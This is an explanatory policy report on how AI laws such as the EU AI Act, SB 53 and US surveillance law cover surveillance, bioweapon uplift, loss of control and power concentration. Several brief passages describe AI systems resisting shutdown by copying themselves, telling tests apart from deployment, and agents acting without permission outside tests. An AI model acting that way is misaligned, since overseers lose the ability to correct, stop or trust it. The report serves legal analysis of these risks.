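# Which Catastrophic and Malicious-Use Risks Existing AI Laws Cover

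## What it means for a law to cover an AI risk

A few statutes written for AI directly address some of its most serious risks. Older laws on weapons or competition cover parts of these risks, and voluntary codes and unpassed bills mention others. Some may not be covered by any rule. State surveillance, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and concentration of power are useful to compare because they arise in such different ways.

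### The four risks

State surveillance is the use of AI by public authorities to monitor, identify or profile people. For example, a police force might run footage of a protest through facial-recognition software and get the name of everyone who marched. The software works as intended, and the officers may well be acting within the law.

The concern with biological weapons is uplift, the help an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do with other available means. For example, a chatbot might help someone with little laboratory training grow a dangerous pathogen by getting them past steps where they would otherwise have failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that general-purpose AI systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards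 to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is much less certain how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later warning, from an international meeting of AI scientists in April 2026, that AI's improving performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. Laws and studies often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

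Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also includes systems that resist or get around human oversight. An agent that briefly evaded its operators would meet this broader definition but probably not the stricter one. The choice of definition affects how to interpret the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on research published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the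 capabilities for loss of control under its definition. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers separately disclosed that agents under test had acted without permission against people and computer systems outside the test.

Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or groups use AI to gather economic, political or military power. If three companies' models ran most of a country's banks, hospitals and ministries, those companies could set the price, change the terms or withdraw the service, and nobody could easily replace them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, defines the risk similarly, as the concentration of power and AI resources "among a few entities or governments", and adds its effects on competition and safety.

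It is common to sort these risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where people use AI for harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goals, and from systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through economies and political systems. Biological weapons and abusive state surveillance are both cases of misuse, though with surveillance the misuser is an official. Concentration of power is a systemic risk and can occur without any AI system behaving badly. The cause matters legally because it affects whom a rule can hold responsible. In cases of misuse, a rule can target the person who used AI for harm. If an AI system escapes control, its developer or operator probably didn't intend that, and a market can become concentrated in three suppliers without anyone breaking a rule.

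The division into four risks is rough. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, found seven speakers who argued that concentrated AI power leads to the surveillance and control of whole populations, which combines two of those risks. It also found eight who held that the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse and that AI systems have no independent will. Someone who accepts that view will see little point in a law on loss of control.

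The term "systemic risk" can cause confusion because its meaning varies between documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for harm from the widespread use of AI, such as disruption of the labour market. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's code of practice includes CBRN uplift and loss of control among its examples.

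### Which documents bind

A binding rule is a rule in force whose breach has a legal consequence. The EU AI Act, for example, sets such rules for developers of the most capable models and backs them with fines. A voluntary code commits only the organisations that sign it. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which carry no penalty for ignoring them. Guidance is an authority's advice about what people should do. A bill is a proposal that has not become law, and it may contain far stronger language than anything in force. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think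 tank CSIS.

In practice, the line between law and voluntary guidance is less clear. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance, so a company that signs is choosing one way to meet a duty it already has. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance addressed to them to mean "obey". In New South Wales, a circular requires government agencies to follow the state's AI assessment framework. A company might be unwise to ignore such pressures, but a court or regulator cannot penalize it for breaching advice as it could for breaching a statute, and that difference matters after a disaster.

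An enacted law may not cover a risk yet. It may take effect a year or more after it passes, or it may only empower a minister to make rules. Schwab and colleagues found an incident-reporting provision of the second kind, which imposes no duty until someone writes the regulations, and at the time nobody had written them.

### Whose duty, and when it applies

AI reaches the public through a chain of organisations. A developer trains a model, another firm may build it into a product, and a hospital or police force then uses the product. Lawyers call this last organisation the deployer, but "user" also works if it includes institutions. A duty that applies to the model falls on its developer, while a duty that applies to the finished product can fall on the user or on the firm that built it.

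A strict law can still miss a risk if it binds the wrong party. A 2025 Brazilian judicial resolution, for example, binds courts in their own use of AI but does not bind the developers of the models. Developers set a model's capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes has no reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a toxin, and could do nothing about it if it found out. The developer can test for that. But a developer may never learn that a police force is using its model to monitor a crowd.

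Rules also differ in what they forbid or control. Schwab and colleagues distinguish prohibitions on capabilities (what a system can do, however people use it), uses (particular applications), and outcomes (specified harmful results). A ban on releasing a model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon would restrict a capability, while the EU AI Act's bans on certain kinds of biometric identification restrict uses.

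An authority can enforce a rule on capability before a model is released, because it can measure the capability before anyone exploits it. A rule on use may deter people, but an authority normally can't enforce it until someone has used the system in a forbidden way. That delay may be tolerable for surveillance, since a court can order a police force to stop and delete what it collected, but no court order can undo a pandemic. The case for acting early is even stronger for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and no one can recall it.

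The main weakness of a capability rule is the test it relies on, because performance before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. For biological weapons, the most relevant test measures human uplift, comparing what people can do with a model to what they can do without it. Schwab and colleagues examined documents from twenty jurisdictions and found this test only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in a description of the UK institute's methods. Lawmakers often use the computing power used in training as a stand-in for capability. It is easy to measure, but a more efficient model can fall below the threshold despite being just as capable.

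### Six questions about coverage

A statute may mention a risk in its preamble and require nothing of anyone. Whether it covers the risk depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Does the law name the risk?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. What must they do?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Who is exempt?

A bad answer to one of the six questions can leave a risk uncovered even if the other five answers are good. Schwab and colleagues make a similar point about the duty to report serious incidents. They say the duty needs an authority to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. If any of these is missing, the duty is unenforceable in practice.

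The American rules on storing dangerous pathogens, which have nothing to do with AI, show what good answers look like. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) specifies the danger by listing individual organisms, including the Ebola virus, the smallpox virus, the plague bacterium and dozens more, together with genetic material that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses. The rules bind individuals and "entities", which include companies, universities and government agencies. They must register, and no one may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, contained that prohibition in the same words in August 2026. To obtain a certificate, an organisation must appoint a responsible official, whom the Attorney General's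 office screens for security.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does the checking for human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service does it for agriculture. In 2024, their joint Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities, carried out 196 inspections, and refused 18 individuals access to the agents. In 2025, the program issued 164 final inspection reports, on average within 19 business days.

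Under the rules, a breach can lead to suspension or revocation of the registration and to civil fines. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one entity to the agriculture department's enforcement service and shared 14 security matters with the FBI. The programme attributes the lack of suspensions and revocations to registered laboratories largely complying, and the inspections offer some support for this. Without the inspections, the figure of zero could equally be due to a regulator's reluctance to act.

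The exemptions are narrow and conditional. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not need to register if it secures and reports the agent and, in most cases, destroys or transfers it within seven days. The rules also exclude small quantities of toxin, up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin per investigator. Government agencies must register, but the agencies themselves are exempt from the security screening.

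This rule also applies before any harm occurs, since unregistered possession is a breach even if the vial never leaves the freezer. But it controls only material, so it does not cover a person who asks a chatbot how to grow the plague bacterium but does not yet possess anything on the list.

### Kinds of law and kinds of evidence

The pathogen rules are an example of a sectoral regime, a body of law written for another field or type of conduct that may also apply to some uses of AI. AI statutes are written specifically for AI. They include the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models. Treaties bind the states that join them. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, mentions neither CBRN uplift nor loss of control.

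A legal text can show that a duty exists on paper, but not that anyone obeys it. Schwab and colleagues note that they recorded what documents require and did not observe whether authorities act on those requirements.

Counting provisions across many texts shows patterns that no single text would reveal, such as a tendency to regulate users and spare developers. But the totals depend on the unit counted. Schwab and colleagues made one record per section of a document, so their totals measure where rules are dense. A long set of voluntary guidelines can add more to the total than one sentence of statute that carries a heavy fine. Counts of news coverage, such as the one in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measure attention. Risks of concentrated power made up just under 1 percent of what that paper classified, but this is poor evidence that the risk is small.

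Incidents test reporting duties, because one can then check whether anyone had to report what happened and whether they did. If no one reported it, the company may have broken the rule, or the rule may not have applied. Many countries send reports about AI through channels built for data breaches or financial crime, so even a serious AI failure may fall outside all of them if it leaks no personal data and involves no suspicious payment.

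*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers between them. The results can indicate which risks specialists think the law should address first, but they depend on how the organisers worded the list. For example, the category "loss of human agency" covers people who hand key decisions to AI and end up feeling disempowered, so a high ranking for it would be weak evidence that experts fear an AI system nobody can shut down.

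## State surveillance: what the law prohibits and whom it exempts

The EU AI Act forbids police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Unless an exception applies, police may not identify people on a protest march by comparing their faces with a database as they go past. The ban does not cover filming the march and running the same software the next day. The Act has separate safeguards for delayed searches, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027. The Act does not apply at all to an intelligence service that runs either kind of search purely for national security.

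Despite these gaps, the Act goes further than most AI rules because it prohibits some uses outright. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as the world's first law to do so. Most other "red lines" for AI come from voluntary codes or companies' own policies.

### The bans in Article 5

The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The original eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and six of them concern surveillance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to add two more prohibitions from 2 December 2026, covering intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

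The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is either unrelated to the setting the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did. A council that moved a family down the housing list because of the parents' parking fines would probably breach the ban. A tax office that used past tax returns to choose whom to audit probably would not, because the data and the audit both concern tax. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

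The ban on crime prediction covers only systems that assess the risk of someone committing an offence "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. It would prohibit a police list of likely burglars drawn up from age, address and temperament, but not software that helps a detective assess someone whom verifiable facts already link to a burglary. The rights group AlgorithmWatch illustrates the danger of such predictions with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which a biased algorithm flagged innocent people as fraudsters and left many in financial ruin. The ban might not cover a similar system today, because a benefits office that added a few facts about each family's claim to the profile could argue that it no longer relied solely on profiling.

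Article 5 also prohibits systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. This matters because a face search can only find people in the database. As worded, the ban applies to the system that does the scraping, but it is less clear that it applies to someone who only searches a database that another company scraped years ago.

A fourth ban, on systems that infer emotions, applies only in workplaces and education. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, explain that this limit reflects the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and students. Under the guidelines, a call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. A supermarket may use cameras to judge whether a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and does not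 track its staff. Software that picks out angry faces in a crowd would not normally breach the ban, so the ban would not normally stop the police from using it at a demonstration, although the same imbalance of power surely exists between a police officer and a protester.

The fifth ban concerns biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodies or behaviour. A system may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. According to the Commission, software that claims to read someone's religion from their face or tattoos would breach this ban. But the Commission does not count clothes and accessories, such as scarves and crosses, as biometric data. Software that picked out everyone wearing a headscarf would therefore seem to escape the ban, although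 it would probably identify Muslims far more reliably than software that studied their faces. The police may also label and filter images they hold lawfully, for example sorting evidence of child abuse by scars or eye colour to help find the victims.

### Live face recognition by the police

The sixth ban prohibits using live identification systems but not selling them. It applies to identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. A private company that does this on police instructions also counts as law enforcement.

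The definition sets no limit in minutes for "real-time", but the Commission suggests that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. Scanning everyone who enters a concert is real-time identification, while searching the recording afterwards for someone who started a fight is not. Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums and railway stations, even if visitors need a ticket, but not prisons, border crossings or social media sites. Filming a demonstration with police body cameras that can identify people would count as remote, because the marchers have not chosen to present their faces.

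The police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious offences the Act lists, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

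These exceptions do not authorise anything by themselves. A police force has to go through several steps before and after it turns on the cameras:

1. The member state passes a law that permits live identification and specifies the purposes and offences. It can be stricter than the Act. Without such a law, the police may not use live identification at all.
2. The police force assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. In an emergency it can register afterwards.
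3. It asks a court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, for permission. In an emergency it can start first, but it must ask within 24 hours.
4. The court or authority decides, on objective evidence or clear indications, whether the search is necessary and proportionate. It limits the period, the area and the people involved. If it refuses permission for a search that has already started, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
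5. The police run the search, only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the strength of a match alone.
6. The police notify the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, and the data protection authority. Both report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes totals without operational details.

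In the Commission's example, a child has been kidnapped and the police have concrete indications that the kidnapper will move the child by car. The police may use live identification to search for the child, but they must set a perimeter and a time limit. They may not use it to identify a shoplifter, because shoplifting fits none of the three purposes.

This procedure is demanding and makes clear who checks, but no procedure could confine the search to its target. To find one child, the system must scan the face of everyone who passes the camera, even though the permission covers only that child.

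Some of the Act's limits on police do not fully apply in Denmark and Ireland. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, traces the rules on police use of live identification, categorisation and individual risk assessment to the EU treaty article on data protection. The other bans rest on the article on the internal market. Because Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU rules on police and criminal justice, Recitals 40 and 41 of the Act exempt the Danish police from the rules based on the data protection article and partly exempt the Irish police.

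### Fines, delays and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 5 risks the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets each member state decide how far public authorities can be fined. Police forces are the authorities most likely to breach the ban on live identification, and in some countries they may never face the maximum fine. The law firm CMS puts the limit for the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million. Fining a police force mainly moves public money from one budget to another, so an order to stop a search and delete the results may do more to change its behaviour.

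Below the bans, the Act has a second tier of "high-risk" systems, which are legal if their developers and users meet duties such as managing risks, keeping records and ensuring human oversight. This tier includes remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, the forms of biometric categorisation that remain legal, and many other police systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

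The delay can be much longer for systems already on the market. The duties apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design does not change, but not until 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so it also covers new copies of an old product. A police force could buy a 2026 model of a face-search system in 2029 and use it for more than a year before the duties began.

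The delay most affects searches of recorded video. Article 26 of the Act, one of the postponed articles, will require police to get approval for such a search within 48 hours if they are looking for a suspect, and will forbid untargeted searches with no link to an offence. Until it applies, police who identify everyone in a march from the previous day's video must comply with data protection law and national police law, but the AI Act adds almost no further requirements. Article 5 has required a fundamental-rights assessment for live identification since February 2025, but the article that describes the assessment is also postponed.

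Enforcement has been slow to begin. Authorities could not fine companies under Article 99 until August 2025, six months after the bans took effect. About a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any enforcement of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This is at least as likely to reflect inaction by the authorities as compliance by companies and police forces. The EU's own reason for the delay was that national authorities were not ready, and there is no inspection record like that of the American pathogen programme to suggest compliance.

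Data protection authorities have done more. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of images on the internet. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which does not mention face recognition by name. The company has disputed that the GDPR applies to it, so even a large fine may not change a foreign developer's behavior.

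### The exclusion for national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the entire EU AI Act, including the bans in Article 5, if they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies.

The word "exclusively" somewhat limits the national security exemption. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers systems with more than one use. A developer that sells a system for both police work and national security has to comply with the Act. If the police use an intelligence service's system, even temporarily, that use comes under the Act. If an intelligence service uses a system sold for police work for national security purposes, the service's use is exempt.

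The Act defines none of the three excluded purposes. When it was still a draft, the rights group ECNL (2022) asked whether military purposes would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention or helping other countries fight terrorism on their own territory. National security is even harder to define. In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from terrorism. Public security, which EU law does cover, has a very similar definition. The court distinguished the two by the seriousness of the threat and by whether it was specific or part of the general risk of disorder. An agency might be able to apply that test to a particular plot, but it is hard to see how a developer could apply it to a product it has not yet sold.

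The same judgment casts doubt on the exclusion itself. The court held that the national security exception in EU law covers only what the state does by itself. If a government makes a telephone company retain or hand over data, EU law applies even when the purpose is national security. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this ruling because it also exempts private companies. In her view the ruling should prevail because it interprets the EU treaties, which rank above ordinary legislation such as the Act. The argument seems sound, but it will have no practical effect until someone brings a case.

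Vogiatzoglou also suggests that the exclusion may matter less than its critics fear. Security agencies buy much of their technology from private companies. A company that also sells to the police would have to build one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which might not be worth the cost. But the recital allows the company to build a single compliant version and the intelligence service to use it without following the rules on use. The rules on use matter most for live identification, because that ban applies only to the user.

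The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a Framework Convention on AI with a similar gap. The convention does not require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence completely. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, but signing alone does not oblige a country to apply it. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Vogiatzoglou finds the exception hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no such exclusion.

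### One system, three users

Suppose a supermarket, a city police force and an intelligence service all use the same face-recognition system, bought from the same company, on the same street.

The supermarket wants an alert when someone it has previously caught stealing walks in. The ban on live identification does not apply, even though the purpose is to prevent crime, because the supermarket is acting on its own behalf. If the police ask it to watch for a suspect, and direct and supervise how it does so, the supermarket becomes part of a police operation and the ban does apply. For its own alerts, the main legal obstacle is the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people and often requires their explicit consent, which shoppers do not give by walking in. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027, or later if the system was already on the market.

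The police may not use live biometric identification to find a shoplifter, but they may use it to find an abducted child if national law allows it and a court approves. The ban does not cover searching the previous day's recording for the shoplifter. That search must still comply with the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

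The intelligence service is looking for a suspected foreign agent and uses the system only for national security, so the AI Act does not require it to get a court's permission, assess the effect on rights or register anything. It could use the system to guess the political opinions of everyone on the street from their faces without breaching the Act. National intelligence law may forbid that, and the people affected could challenge it under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the service requires the supermarket to hand over its video, the 2020 judgment suggests that EU data protection law applies to the handover.

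The hardest case is when the intelligence service identifies someone and passes the name to the police. The recital suggests that the Act should apply once the police use the system's results to investigate a crime. But the person under investigation may never learn where the name came from, so they would have little chance of raising the issue in court.

### Whether the exclusion goes too far

Rights groups argue that the exclusion removes the most serious surveillance from the law. Intelligence services have the widest access to data and do the most in secret, so the people they watch are the least able to complain. ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology have criticised the exclusion. Verfassungsblog describes a fear that governments will invoke the exclusion well beyond real threats to the state, for example to manage their borders. Some European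 governments have already cited national security to resist EU scrutiny, after it emerged that they had used Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone.

Governments reply that the EU does not have the power to regulate this area. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility" of each member state. The Act's recital adds that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules, and that international law is a better framework for military AI. On this view, the exclusion leaves each service bound by the law that already governs it.

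There is some evidence that other laws can restrain intelligence services. In 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because the safeguards were inadequate, though it accepted that mass interception could be legal with better ones. This protection is slow and depends on someone discovering the surveillance. The applicants had brought the case in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed the programme.

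The governments' argument is strongest on who should make the rules, but it does not show that the national rules are adequate. A country could accept sole responsibility for its intelligence service and still forbid it to score citizens or infer their religion from their faces. Without such a national law, the only limits are general principles of necessity and proportionality, which a court has to apply case by case. The same weakness would matter if officials tried to use surveillance to seize power, since they could describe their opponents as a threat to the state.

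### The United States and China

The United States has no federal statute like Article 5. The main limit on government surveillance is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts have traditionally held that people have little right to privacy in what they do in public or in the information they give to companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception and held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations. It reasoned that such detailed records reveal much more than an officer could learn by following someone. That reasoning would seem to apply to a citywide network of facial recognition cameras, but the court described its decision as narrow, and the decision does not settle whether police need a warrant to use one.

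Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the procedures each year, but not each target. The programme also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement for these searches in a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for two years, to April 2026. If the law lapses, its transitional terms allow surveillance that the court has already approved to continue for a time. Section 702 does not specifically restrict AI, so an agency that can legally search the messages by hand can generally use a model to do it faster.

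Agencies can also avoid needing a warrant by buying data. Apps collect people's locations and sell them to brokers, and several federal agencies have bought from those brokers. The agencies have taken the position that buying data on the open market is not a search. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for many such purchases. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. AI makes this gap more important because it can sort through records of millions of people's movements, which are otherwise of limited use.

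The strongest American law on biometric data, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The law exempts state and local government agencies and their contractors, but it has still affected the police indirectly. To settle a lawsuit under the law in 2022, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the country and, for five years, to the police in Illinois. The EU's ban on scraping has not yet led to a similar restriction.

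China's rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules require organisations to have a specific purpose and a real need for face recognition, and to offer another way to verify identity where one would work. An organisation that relies on consent must get it separately and let people withdraw it. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days. Nobody may install face-recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms.

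The Chinese measures give residents whose apartment buildings require a face scan at the gate protections that most Americans lack. They limit the state much less. Cameras that recognise faces in public places must be necessary for public security and must have clear signs. The police can easily show that cameras are necessary because they decide much of what public security requires, and they do not need the court permission that EU police need for live identification. The European and Chinese rules are fairly similar for supermarkets but very different for police forces. Neither the AI Act nor the Chinese measures limit intelligence services much.

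### Limits in contracts

Where the law does not prohibit a use, a developer can try to restrict it by contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disputed such restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government could buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant and use AI to combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no intention of conducting illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

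The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic challenged this in court in March. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and, after criticism, added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with purchased data.

The disagreement was partly about what "surveillance" means. If an agency can legally buy location data, a promise to obey the law does not prevent it from analysing that data in bulk. A contract can prohibit this, but only for one company's models and only while the agency remains a customer, and the agency can switch to a competitor with looser terms. The developer may also be unable to tell whether the agency is keeping its promise, especially if the model runs on a classified network.

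## Frontier-model laws: how they define catastrophe and what they require

A frontier-model law puts duties on every company that develops sufficiently capable models, whereas a contract between a developer and an agency binds only those two. California was the first American state to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions. The EU AI Act covers many of the same models, but it defines the danger more broadly and sets much larger fines.

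SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Besides the shutdown requirement, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". When Newsom vetoed it in 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, and the newsletter article *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write their recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection into law. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

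### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need more than three years to do that many. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it with further training.

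Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The most important duties apply only to large developers. A startup that had spent billions of investors' dollars on training but had not yet sold anything would not be a large developer, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

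Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply. But a threshold meant for a few exceptional models may soon cover fairly ordinary ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

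A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with far less computing. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended version does not. Specialised biology models also tend to fall below the thresholds.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. By contrast, a federal executive order that created a voluntary scheme for frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring.

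### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
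- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage under the law. If a rogue trading agent cut the value of a bank's shares by $5 billion and caused no other loss, the event would not qualify as a catastrophe.

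The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. An AI system that helped a government monitor its critics for ten years, or helped one company take over an industry, would probably never cause such an incident. Of the four risks compared here, SB 53 therefore covers biological weapons and loss of control but largely leaves out state surveillance and concentration of power.

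The definition also has three explicit exclusions, one of which covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that recites a toxin recipe from a published textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model gathers facts from fifty obscure papers and explains how they fit together. Each fact is public, but the explanation may not be available anywhere else in a similar form, and it is probably what a novice needs most.

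SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed hundreds of people, the risk of those deaths would not count. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. The law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal agency might be able to override some of a developer's duties by agreement.

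The last exclusion is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas for weapons of mass destruction it is enough that the model helps a human. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If such an attack had caused $2 billion of damage, the developer could have argued that it fell outside the definition because the hackers supervised the model. A criminal who approves each step of an attack may do as much harm as an agent working alone, so the difference in treatment is hard to justify.

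### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

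Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, but nobody has to approve the report. Smaller developers only have to include basic information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

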